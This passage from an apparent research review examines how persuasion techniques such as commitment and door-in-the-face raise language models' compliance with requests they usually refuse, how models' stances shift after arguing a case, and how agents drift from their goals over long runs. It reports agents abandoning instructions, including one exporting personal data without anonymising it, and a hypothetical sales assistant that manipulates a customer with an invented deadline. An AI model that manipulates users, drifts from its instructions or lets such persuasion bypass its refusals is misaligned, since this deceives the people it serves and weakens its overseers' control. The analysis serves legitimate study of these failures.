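| Reciprocity (a favour first) | 24% | 31% | 7 |
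| All seven | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16 |

Each principle raised compliance in each model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Commitment accounted for about a third of the total gain.

Meincke and colleagues warn against treating the table as a ranking of the principles. Compliance in the control column ranged from 19% to 57%, even though every control made the same six requests to the same three models. Differences in wording that were not meant to persuade changed compliance as much as the commitment technique did. The researchers also chose requests that the models sometimes granted and sometimes refused, because only those let compliance both rise and fall. Compliance might not change at all for a request that a model always refuses.

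The pooled gain fell from about 39 points in the pilot to 16 in the larger study. The models, the requests and the scoring all changed between the two studies, so we can't conclude from the drop that reasoning protects a model.

In the published example, the commitment test also fails to isolate the effect of a first yes. The control is a single message containing the target request, while the commitment version first has the model fully answer an easier, related request. Besides a first yes, this adds an earlier turn and a worked example of the kind of answer the user wants, so a model may comply with the target request because it is continuing the pattern.

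In the reciprocity test's published example, the user supplies the answer to an easier related request in both versions, so the model has similar information in its context. Compliance was only 24% in one version and 31% in the other. This suggests that it matters whether the earlier answer appears as the model's own message, although the prompts also differ in other ways.

### A first no

Refusing a large request can make people more likely to agree to a smaller one. In 1975, Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo, and about 17% agreed. Among students who had first turned down a request to counsel young offenders every week for two years, 50% agreed to the zoo trip. This is the *door-in-the-face* technique, and the usual explanation is that people see the smaller request as a concession and make one in return. If models try to be consistent,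 an earlier refusal should instead make them more likely to refuse again.

The door-in-the-face technique has replicated better than foot-in-the-door. *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes how a team in Cologne repeated the original experiment with 410 people and found almost the same pattern. The average effect is still small. In *50-Year Review of the Door-in-the-Face Message Strategy*, Feeley (2025) found that the technique had a correlation of 0.14 with what people agree to do and 0.08 with what they actually do.

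Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tried the door-in-the-face technique on nine models. Each of the 60 target requests asks for one critical opinion that models often decline to give. The user makes each target request under four conditions: with no opening, after a much larger version of the request, after a harmless question on the same topic, and after a large request on an unrelated topic. The final reply counts as compliance only if two model judges from other companies agree that it complies.

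| Model | Asked directly | Harmless question first | Unrelated large request first | Larger version first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
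| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% |

(The figures for unrelated requests come from a separate comparison, in which the direct rates differed by up to about two points.)

The larger request raised compliance by 36.5 points on Claude Opus 5 and by smaller amounts on three other Anthropic models. It lowered compliance by 23.0 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.0 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 15.5 on GPT-5.6 Sol. The changes on the other two models were too small to distinguish from chance.

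The harmless question lowered compliance on every model, which helps address the weakness in the commitment test. Jordan reports that on GPT-5 mini, the commitment technique of Meincke and colleagues raised the share of replies that weren't refusals from 32.7% to 65.8%. If any earlier answer had that effect, a harmless question should have raised compliance too, but it lowered it by 34.5 points. However, the two studies use very different requests, and a harmless question made little difference on a second set of requests taken from public refusal tests. An earlier turn alone probably doesn't explain the commitment result, but the worked example still might explain it.

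The unrelated request separates the effect of having refused something from the effect of the user's retreat to a smaller version of the request. On all nine models, compliance was 0.7 to 22.8 points higher after the related request than after the unrelated one, so the retreat seems to raise compliance on every model. The effect of the earlier refusal itself varied by model, raising compliance on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 and sharply lowering it on Haiku 4.5.

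These results are hard to explain by one general drive towards consistency, which would make a first yes raise compliance and a first no lower it. Of the three models tested in both studies, only Haiku 4.5 showed both effects. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash became more compliant after a yes but hardly changed after a no. Opus 5, which Meincke and colleagues didn't test, changed in the opposite direction to the one a consistency drive would produce.

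Jordan suggests a narrower kind of consistency, in which a model keeps to the reason it gave for refusing. A model that declined the large request because nobody could know the answer for certain can still offer a modest opinion without contradicting itself, but one that declined because the content was unacceptable has the same reason to refuse a smaller portion of it. This would explain why the technique produced no significant gain on the requests from public refusal tests, most of which ask for something usable instead of an opinion. But Jordan infers the explanation from behaviour alone, and it doesn't account for why model families react so differently to an unrelated refusal.

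Opus 5 refused the larger request outright in only 57.5% of conversations and often gave part of the answer in the rest. It granted the smaller request 42.3% of the time after an outright refusal, compared with at least 97% otherwise. Part of its gain therefore looks more like a foot-in-the-door effect. When Jordan kept only the outright refusals and compared each request with itself, a gain of 27 to 34 points remained, depending on the weighting.

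All 60 requests follow one template, and Jordan selected them because Opus 5 had refused each at least once in four attempts. Other kinds of request could produce a different split between the models.

### Sticking with a failing investment

In both studies, a user asks for something and the model grants or refuses it. Investment experiments are closer to a persuader's situation, because the model makes a choice, learns that it went badly and decides what to do next. People in this situation often put more money into their own failing choice, a tendency called *escalation of commitment*.

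Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran 6,500 trials with o4-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model. The model first gave 10 million dollars to one of two company divisions, then saw five years of results and divided another 20 million between them. When its chosen division had done badly, it gave that division 4.65 million on average, compared with 5.18 million when a predecessor had made the same bad choice. People show the reverse pattern, giving more when the bad choice was their own.

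As an adviser, the model never supported an executive's plan to reinvest in a failing division, but it supported the opposite plan, to move the money elsewhere, in only 12.6% of trials. It may simply have been reluctant to endorse any plan after bad results.

Two other set-ups produced persistence. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals for three rounds, they stayed with the failing division in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other advised. If the result holds, it matters for long conversations, because discussion seems to have produced the persistence that the earlier choice alone did not. However, the paper gives the average share for one division as 0.462 in one condition and 0.992 in the other, but 0.487 overall. The groups were nearly equal in size, so those three numbers can't all be right.

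In the last set-up, the prompt described an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years and whose savings and reputation depended on it. The model gave that division 69% of the budget. Barkett and colleagues compare this with an even split, but they didn't run a version without the personal pressures, so the experiment can't show how much those pressures increased the division's share. Also, the executive the model was playing had made the earlier choices, not the model itself, so it may have written what such a character would plausibly do.

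A sales assistant also plays a character. This last result suggests that if the shop's prompt described a salesperson whose job depended on selling service plans, the description could affect the assistant's behavior from the first message, before it had committed to anything.

### From a user who escalates to a persuader that does

A persuader may drift because a model's earlier messages are part of the text it processes before each reply. Meincke and colleagues found that a model is more likely to grant a larger request when one of its earlier messages grants a small one. Similarly, the mild pressure in a persuader's earlier messages should make stronger pressure more likely.

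The last step doesn't follow, because in the experiments the user supplies the larger request and the model only has to say yes or no. Dana's assistant invents a deadline at turn five without being asked. Consistency with its earlier messages would explain why it keeps using selective facts, but not why it moves to something worse.

Suppose Dana asks at turn four whether a repair next year would be expensive. An honest answer would mention the guarantee, which would make the one-sided message at turn three look misleading. A model that avoids contradicting itself might leave the guarantee out again. This omission would be a commitment effect, and the manipulation score would stay about the same.

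Commitment could turn random variation into drift, but only if it keeps the assistant from returning to a milder level once it has gone further. Suppose the score starts at 0.1 in turn one and moves up or down by 0.1 each turn with equal probability. Ignoring the floor at zero, the average stays at 0.1 however long the conversation lasts. If the score can't move back down, it still rises half the time and otherwise stays where it is, so the average increases by 0.05 a turn and reaches 0.35 by turn six. None of these experiments tests whether commitment prevents the assistant from moving back.

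The assistant could also escalate because Dana hesitates. Hesitation gives a model with a sales goal a reason to try something new, just as repeated rejections gave the agents in Smith and colleagues' study more occasions to make false claims. If hesitation is the cause, the assistant might escalate just as much even if its earlier messages had been entirely fair.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by replacing the assistant's mildly manipulative messages with fair ones in some conversations, and by making Dana's latest message either neutral or a refusal. If manipulative messages led to equally manipulative replies, the commitment effect would only maintain the level of manipulation. If they led to more manipulative replies even when Dana stayed neutral, the assistant would be escalating on its own. If the replies got worse only after a refusal, Dana's resistance would be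 the likelier cause. Another version could attribute the same earlier messages to a colleague who had handed over the chat, as Barkett and colleagues did with the predecessor's investment, to test whether it matters that the assistant wrote them.

Commitment could also work in the shop's favour. If the assistant had to mention the two-year guarantee in its first message, leaving it out at turn four would contradict what it had already told Dana. The shop could test this by running the same simulated customers with and without that opening.

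## Stance experiments: does arguing a case change the model's position?

Granting one request can make a model more likely to grant the next, but it may do so without changing its position. Dana's assistant could press harder every turn while its stance on the service plan stayed the same. To test whether a model's stance also changes, stance experiments have it argue or read a case and then state its own position.

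Arguing a case from its own knowledge should not change a model's position, because the essay contains no evidence the model lacked before. Writing may make some considerations more prominent, but a one-sided essay does this only for the considerations that favor its side.

### Essays for and against Putin

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that psychologists have long used on people. Someone who writes an essay against their own view often moves towards the essay's view, especially if they believe they chose to write it. The usual explanation is that people who believe they had a choice must reconcile the essay with their beliefs, because they can't attribute it to an order.

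In the first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and, as a control, 50 about the normal distribution. The researchers then announced an unrelated task and told the model to ignore the essay and give its true perceptions. It rated Putin on four seven-point scales, including how good a leader he is. Its ratings were higher than in the control after a favourable essay and lower after a critical one, by almost the same amount.

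The second study, with 900 conversations, varied how the researchers asked for the essay. In some conversations, they demanded one kind. In others, they told GPT-4o that it could choose freely, but that they already had more of one kind, so the other would be more useful. The table gives the average rating of Putin in standard deviations above or below the overall mean.

| Essay | No choice | Choice |
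|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the two kinds of Putin essay was 2.32 when GPT-4o was given a choice. It was 1.76, about three quarters as large, when GPT-4o was following an order.

Lehr and colleagues call these effects enormous by the standards of research on people, which don't apply here. They calculate effect size by dividing the gap between groups by the spread of ratings within each group. That spread reflects differences between people in a human experiment, but here it reflects only how much one model's answers vary from run to run. A modest change in the ratings can therefore produce a huge effect size.

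### Consistency or context

Lehr and colleagues interpret the results as a functional analogue of the human drive towards consistency, and even of a sense of self, though they don't suggest that GPT-4o is conscious. A simpler explanation is that the essay is still in the text the model processes when it answers, and a page of praise makes further praise more likely, whatever the model would have answered without it.

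Both explanations predict that ratings will follow the essay, so the first study can't separate them. The choice condition helps because, if the essay acts only as context, it should steer the next answer the same way whether or not GPT-4o was given a choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that context may explain the shift without a choice, which is unusual in people, but they argue that it can't explain the extra shift with one. To check whether GPT-4o had written better essays when it could choose, they had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays for quality and for how positive they were. Adjusting for those ratings hardly changed the result.

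This counts against the simplest version of the context explanation, in which only the essay's tone matters. But the offer of a choice is also part of the context. In human writing, someone who volunteers to praise a politician usually likes him, while someone ordered to do so may not. A model that has learned this pattern could give higher ratings after a "free" choice without any drive to be consistent. One test would be to show a model another writer's essay, say whether that writer had a choice, and ask the model to predict the writer's rating of Putin. If the choice changed these predictions as much as it changed the model's own ratings, the extra shift could be explained without a sense of self.

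Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, make a related objection. They argue that everything a model does depends on its context, and that models often react strongly to small changes in a prompt. They repeated the first Putin study in three versions, each comparing essays the model had written with essays supplied in the user's message. The model's ratings shifted in the direction of the essay whether or not the model had written it.

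The basic shift therefore replicates, even when the model hasn't argued the case itself. Authorship could still add to the shift, and testing that would require comparing the sizes of the shifts across conditions. The critique repeats only the first study, so it doesn't test the choice result. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues present new data that they say invalidate the critique's evidence.

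This dispute matters little for Dana's shop, because a system prompt that tells an assistant to sell the service plan resembles the no-choice condition, where most of the shift still occurred.

### When the model's own name is on the argument

Cummins and colleagues also claim that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's, but other experiments suggest that this is overstated. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models are less uncertain about what comes next after text they wrote themselves than after text from other models, even when all the models play the same character. The effect appears only after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Authorship can therefore affect a model's predictions within the same context, though this doesn't show that a model finds its own arguments more convincing.

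*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that a model was less likely to change its answer when it could see its first choice. The model chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model, and then gave a final answer. In some runs, the researchers hid its first answer by replacing it with "xx". Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, changed its answer in 32.5% of runs when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. The effect vanished when the researchers credited the visible answer to another model, which suggests that Gemma wasn't merely copying nearby text.

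Moral questions give a similar result, but mainly in some models. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (July 2026), Wang and Koch asked eight models to place themselves on a seven-point scale for 78 moral dilemmas. They then planted a position the model had not preferred, presenting it as a previous answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted a trial as a commitment if the model then gave the planted position a higher probability than the one it had originally preferred.

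| Model | Credited to the model itself | Credited to the user | Credited to another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |

In the other five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between the model itself and another AI was only 5 to 27 percentage points. Wang and Koch call these five newer, though elsewhere they group one of them, Phi-4, with the older models. The weaker effect may still be good news for users of current models, and it's a reason not to generalise from GPT-4o's essays.

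Much of the effect came from the word "your". On a smaller set of dilemmas, GPT-4o committed in 80.6% of trials after "Note that your previous answer was", but in only 13.3% after the same note without "your". Qwen-3.7-Max committed about three times as often with "your" as with neutral wording. None of the variations had much effect on GPT-5.4.

Wang and Koch then challenged the committed models with an argument for each model's original position. Seven of the eight models kept between 26% and 47% of their commitments, and the eighth, Qwen-2.5, kept 86%. Wang and Koch attribute this to the earlier commitment, but the challenge was a separate request that restated the planted position, so the models may have been responding to the restatement.

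No model in this experiment argued for the planted position, so the result shows that a label can influence a model, a narrower finding than self-persuasion. Dana's assistant wrote its sales messages itself, so its case doesn't require a false label.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests how a stance could drift in stages. When Wang and Koch presented an argument for a position at most two points from the model's own, the model's average answer moved 30% to 50% of the way there. For positions four or more points away, it moved only 7% to 24% of the way. A series of arguments for nearby positions might therefore move a model further than one argument for a distant position, if each new answer became the starting point for the next, but Wang and Koch didn't test this. On a small set of factual questions, the distance between positions made no clear difference.

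### Ten rounds with another model

In a sales conversation, the target argues back. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied such exchanges in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They recorded each model's answers to 30 moral dilemmas and 30 questions about whether to grant a sensitive request, put the model through a discussion, and asked again.

In the debates, two models took opposite sides and tried to convince each other. In the persuasion setting, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind with an assigned technique, such as information or empathy. Geng and colleagues measured both stated belief and behaviour. To measure behaviour, they gave the model a task and tools, and a judge decided which position its choice of action implied. The table shows the share of answers or actions that changed sides, and its persuasion columns are for the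 information technique.

| Model | Belief, debate | Behaviour, debate | Belief, persuasion | Behaviour, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

Behaviour changed too. Three of the models changed their stated beliefs more often than their behaviour, while Claude Sonnet 4 did the opposite. The percentages don't show whether the same cases changed on both measures, so even equal percentages wouldn't prove that a model acted on its new opinion. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, most of the change in stated belief came in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation continued. A shop that only asked its assistant for an opinion could miss that later change in behaviour.

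Some of these changes would probably have happened without any discussion. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven models gave verdicts, saw one another's verdicts and arguments, and voted again. Nearly all the changes (96.3%, excluding ties) went towards the majority, but most also occurred when the models reconsidered without seeing their peers' responses, so the peers mainly determined the direction of the changes. Geng and colleagues' main figures don't subtract the changes that repeating the question would produce by itself, and their safety questions were ones on which different models already disagreed, where answers may be less stable.

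The larger problem is that these results don't isolate the effect of a model's own arguing. The persuasion figures measure how models respond to being persuaded, whereas Dana's assistant is doing the persuading. In a debate, each model argues but also encounters an opponent's case. If a model began by defending its original view and ended up abandoning it, the opponent's case must have outweighed any effect of the model's own arguments.

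Geng and colleagues also had models read political texts that were not addressed to them, and the results give some support to the context explanation. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions after reading. In a smaller follow-up with conservative texts, it changed 90% of its positions, even when the researchers masked the 200 sentences most related to each question. The general slant of a long text seems able to change an answer even without the passages that discuss the issue.

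### Whether the shift lasts and affects later work

If nearby text causes the shift, unrelated conversation might undo it. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested this with three small models. Each model took a side on a controversial claim, read an argument for the other side, and stated its position again. The researchers checked its position a final time after eight unrelated questions and answers.

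With GPT-4.1 nano, the most effective tactic was an appeal to authority, which produced a change that lasted through the unrelated exchanges in 69.4% of trials. In another 20.9%, the model changed its position and then reverted. But lasting changes also occurred in 51.5% of trials with no persuasive tactic, so the appeal added only about 18 percentage points. With Mistral NeMo, tactics added up to 13 points over the baseline. Llama 3.1 8B changed its position in 86.7% of trials without a tactic, and every tactic made lasting changes less common. In a model this unstable, a final answer that differs from the first is poor evidence of persuasion.

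Jeong and colleagues next gave agents running on GPT-4.1 nano a web research or coding task unrelated to the earlier argument. Before starting, each agent had to restate the new position in its own words and name a consideration it would apply in future. Agents given persuasive text took 56% longer on web research and visited 16.3% more domains than agents given neutral text.

The comparison with agents that had read no added text changes the picture:

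| Measure | No added text | Neutral text | Persuasive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research time | 83 seconds | 61 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Domains visited | 2.47 | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| Coding time | 21 seconds | 51 seconds | 25 seconds |

On all three measures, the neutral text produced the unusual result, while the agent worked much the same with the persuasive text as with no added text. The web effect was also similar whether or not the agent had changed its position, and the models' susceptibility to persuasion didn't reliably predict how much their later work changed. The experiment shows that earlier conversation can affect later work, but gives little reason to think a changed stance was the cause.

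In a separate test, agents received a statement about a claim directly before the web task. They made 3.2 searches on average after a statement of belief, compared with 4.4 after a statement of disbelief and 4.3 after a neutral one. So a recently stated position can alter unrelated work, though it's hard to see why believing the claim should make an agent search less.

### Yielding to the user

Models also change position because the user wants them to, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user spent five turns either pressing a model for its opinion or arguing with it. The study tested 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, from euthanasia to economic policy. A judge read the conversation and classified the model's last reply as agreement, disagreement, neutrality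 or refusal.

To separate a real position from mirroring, Nogueira and colleagues ran each topic with a user who agreed with a claim, one who disagreed and one who was undecided. A model that supports legal euthanasia in all three conversations has a fairly stable position. One that supports it with the first user and opposes it with the second is following the user. The median rate of such mirroring was 50% when users asked for the model's opinion and 79% when they argued without asking for it. (The paper also describes the increase as two- to threefold, which those medians don't bear out.)

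In a sales conversation, yielding and self-persuasion move the assistant's position in opposite directions. Dana doubts that the plan is worth 120 dollars, so an assistant that yields to Dana should become less favourable to the plan, while one persuaded by its own sales talk should become more favourable. The two effects could also cancel out and leave an answer that looks stable.

The Putin experiment lacks this separation, because a user who asks for a favourable essay may seem to want a favourable rating as well. Lehr and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking for the model's true perceptions, but an instruction can't guarantee that the model ignores the hint. Stronger designs would vary who wrote the text and what the user believes:

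| Comparison | If the text steers the answer | If authorship matters | If the model yields to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same essay, written by the model or presented as the user's view | Equal shifts | Larger shift after the model's own essay | Larger shift after the user's essay |
| An essay for the plan, at the request of a user who opposes it | Towards the plan | Towards the plan | Away from the plan |

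More than one of these influences could operate at once, so the size of each shift matters as well as its direction. Each comparison also needs control conversations in which the model only answers the question twice, to measure how often its answer changes by chance.

Dana's shop could run a version of this test with simulated customers who stay sceptical throughout. After turn six, it would copy the conversation, remove the sales instructions, and ask the model whether the plan is good value for someone with a two-year guarantee. It would do the same with a second copy, but with the assistant's sales messages replaced by plain facts about the plan. If the answer were more favourable in the first copy, the sales messages would have caused the difference, and the customer's doubts could not explain it. A third copy could credit the sales messages to a colleague, as in the commitment experiment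 proposed earlier, to test whether authorship matters.

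## Long simulations: does drift keep growing?

Most of the conversations described so far lasted ten turns or fewer, which can be too short to tell whether drift will level off or keep growing. Longer runs can show which happens, but most of them involve agents doing other tasks, such as managing investments or writing code, so the results apply only partly to persuasion.

### Drift in a simulated investment fund

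*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) reports runs of more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The paper is the conference version of the technical report described in the first section, and it uses the same drift score. A run that follows the goal better than its baseline counts as zero, so random variation alone gives a small positive average over 20 runs. If one run does 0.1 worse than its baseline and another does 0.1 better, the average score is 0.05, although the agents didn't drift overall.

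The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all now obsolete. In one setting, they received emails and news articles favouring a competing goal for 30 steps, each representing a quarter of trading. When the system prompt only stated the goal, drift scores reached 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

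A stronger prompt helped less when agents had to pursue profit for 2 to 64 steps as a means to an end, then return to cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, even without emails and articles pushing it to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for purchases never rose above zero in 240 runs, and its adherence was nearly perfect according to the abstract. But in the longest and hardest version, its drift score for failing to sell leftover holdings was 0.72 out of 1.

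At the end of each run, the researchers also asked the agent what goal it was following. Agents that had drifted more were more likely to name the competing goal or a mixture of that goal and the original one. Dana's shop could easily ask its assistant the same question, though an honest-sounding answer wouldn't prove that the assistant had behaved well.

### Why late behaviour resembles the record

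The length of the text alone explains little of the drift. Arike and colleagues tested whether an agent loses its goal because the system prompt becomes a smaller share of the growing text, the explanation suggested earlier for persuasion attempts that fade. They replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, and drift was much lower on nearly every measure.

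Next, the researchers cleared the agent's context after the profit phase but kept its portfolio and system prompt. Drift no longer rose with the length of that phase. The cause must therefore be something in the earlier text, which included the agent's own purchases, tool results and the messages it had received.

To test whether agents copy their own past behaviour, Arike and colleagues kept the incoming messages but replaced everything the agent had done with a meaningless sentence. The more of these sentences the record contained, the worse the agents did afterwards. The agents whose performance fell most also tended to be the ones that had drifted most in the original runs, but most of those correlations weren't statistically significant. An agent that copies the meaningless sentence also can't buy any stocks, so it gets a high drift score without having adopted another goal. The researchers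 call this evidence only suggestive.

In the last test, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each continued the other's record. GPT-4o mini drifted less than when it continued its own. Sonnet made some misaligned purchases, which it had never done when continuing its own record. Most of these differences were also too small to rule out chance, and Sonnet still did much better than GPT-4o mini.

Copying is the best explanation from these tests, and the strongest evidence for it comes from emptying the context. But neither copying nor the commitment effect explains why Dana's assistant would try its first guilt trip.

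Copying may also reach its full strength quickly. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had 12 models give yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, 90% of which went the same way. The earlier verdicts shifted the next one by about five percentage points on average, and 50 had no more effect than five. The shift was about twice as large for items the model was already unsure about as for the rest. But in the investment fund, longer records did more harm. This may be because judging a new item is simpler than reversing an investment policy, but neither study tests that.

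### Taking over from a weaker agent

In their original report, Arike and colleagues advised against using the simulation to compare future models because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Menon, Saebo and colleagues nevertheless used it in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) and found a way to make it difficult again.

The researchers tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. (Newer models have since replaced most of these.) With a strong prompt, all five kept to the profit goal with almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted. The researchers then gave the five models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and let them manage the fund for ten more steps.

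Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued the drift in the record they inherited and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had difficulty pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently pursued the right goal. When the inherited record included 32 steps spent on another goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right one within ten steps.

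In the detour test, the other models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. A persuader could fail in the same way. Suppose the shop moves Dana's chat to a stronger model after turn five, when the weaker one has already invented a deadline. The new assistant might write only accurate messages but never tell Dana that the deadline was false. A check of only the new assistant's messages would find nothing wrong, but Dana would still believe that the offer ends tonight.

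The shop could instruct the new assistant to check and correct earlier claims, or replace the transcript with a summary of the facts. The emptied-context result suggests a summary may reduce copying. But the assistant can't correct a false claim it doesn't know about, so the summary would have to list what Dana has been told.

Editing the system prompt partway through a simulation may not be enough to redirect a model. Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the prompt after 15 steps and kept the same model running. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently stuck to the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the reasoning version of Claude usually switched too. A simple obedience test did not predict which models would inherit drift. Qwen3 mostly followed the system prompt when a user message contradicted it, yet it was among the worst at resisting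 drift from an inherited record.

The pressure result comes from a single GPT-4o mini run, which may have been unusual. In a second simulation, where agents sorted the queue in a hospital emergency room, most models recovered well after a takeover. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio. A sales conversation probably leaves more room for confusion than either, because the right next message is rarely obvious.

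A model that holds its goal in one task can also lose it in another. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and an instruction to put one value ahead of another. In one experiment, the instruction put speed ahead of a security check, while comments in the code contained arguments for security. According to a model judge, GPT-5 mini broke the instruction in none of the runs at first and in all of them by the ninth task. When the instruction put security first and the comments contained arguments for speed, the model rarely broke the instruction.

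Saebo and colleagues conclude that models drift more readily when an instruction opposes something they already value strongly. This is mildly encouraging for Dana, because a rule against false claims should agree with what developers train models to value. The model might then abandon the sales goal before the honesty rule, but this isn't guaranteed. Under pressure from comments, one of the three models, Grok Code Fast 1, exported personal data without anonymising it, despite an instruction to protect privacy.

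### An equation for drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift in a conversation settles at a level instead of growing without end. They compare the model under test with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which processes the same conversation and the original goal. At turn *t*, each model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Let qₜ be the test model's probabilities and pₜ the reference model's. The drift measure Dₜ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

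Dₜ = Σ qₜ log(qₜ / pₜ)

If the test model assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two possible tokens, and the reference assigns 0.5 to each, the divergence is about 0.19 (using natural logarithms). The divergence is zero if both models assign the same probabilities.

The proposed equation for how this changes from turn to turn is:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + gₜ(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

The term gₜ(Dₜ) is the systematic change, which depends on the current divergence. The term ηₜ is random variation, and δₜ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. The settled level, D∗, is the divergence at which the expected change is zero.

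Dongre and colleagues assume that the random variation never exceeds a fixed size ε and that gₜ is monotone, meaning that it only ever rises or only ever falls as divergence grows. They also assume that any distance from D∗ shrinks each turn by a factor λ between 0 and 1. With an average correction of δ̄, this gives the following limit:

|Dₜ − D∗| ≤ λᵗ |D₀ − D∗| + (ε − δ̄) / (1 − λ)

The conclusion that drift settles depends on the shrinking factor. If gₜ(D) were 0.1D, it would still be monotone, but divergence would grow by 10% every turn. The mathematics shows that drift settles if something pulls it back strongly enough, and only experiments can establish whether anything does.

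The limit also fails when corrections are stronger than the random variation, because the right-hand side eventually becomes negative and a distance can't be negative. A simpler approach is to let reminders change the settled level itself.

### A worked case with reminders

Suppose drift on some scale follows this rule:

d(t+1) = 0.8 d(t) + 0.1

Each turn removes a fifth of the existing drift and adds 0.1. When drift is 0.5, these amounts are equal, so it stays there. From any other level, it moves toward 0.5.

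Now suppose that every fifth turn the shop's software inserts a reminder that takes off another 0.1. Averaged over five turns, the reminder removes 0.02 a turn, so the net addition is 0.08 and the average level is 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4. Starting from zero, drift develops as follows:

| Turn | No reminder | Reminder every fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
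| Long run | 0.50 | Between 0.35 and 0.44 |

Each reminder's effect fades to about a third of its original size after five turns, and if the shop stopped sending reminders, drift would climb back to 0.5.

Without reminders, the first six values are 0.10, 0.18, 0.24, 0.30, 0.34 and 0.37. A little random error in each score could easily lead a reader of Dana's six-turn conversation to mistake this for steady growth.

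### What reminders achieved

Dongre and colleagues tested reminders in τ-bench, a set of simulated conversations between customers and service agents for shops and airlines. The model under test played the customer, and reminders at turns four and seven restated the customer's goal. A model judge also rated how well each reply fitted the customer's goal and profile, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Divergence | With reminders | Judge's rating | With reminders |
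|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and the ratings rose by about half a point or more. These are useful gains from a couple of sentences, but none of the three models got close to the reference, and all three are small or old by current standards.

The evidence that drift settles at a stable level is weaker. Without reminders, divergence in τ-bench stayed within a narrow band from early to late turns. Dongre and colleagues take this as a sign of equilibrium, but a Llama model differs from GPT-4.1 from its first reply, so if the difference hardly changes afterwards, there was little drift to level off.

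They also estimated the settled level by fitting a line to the turn-to-turn changes:

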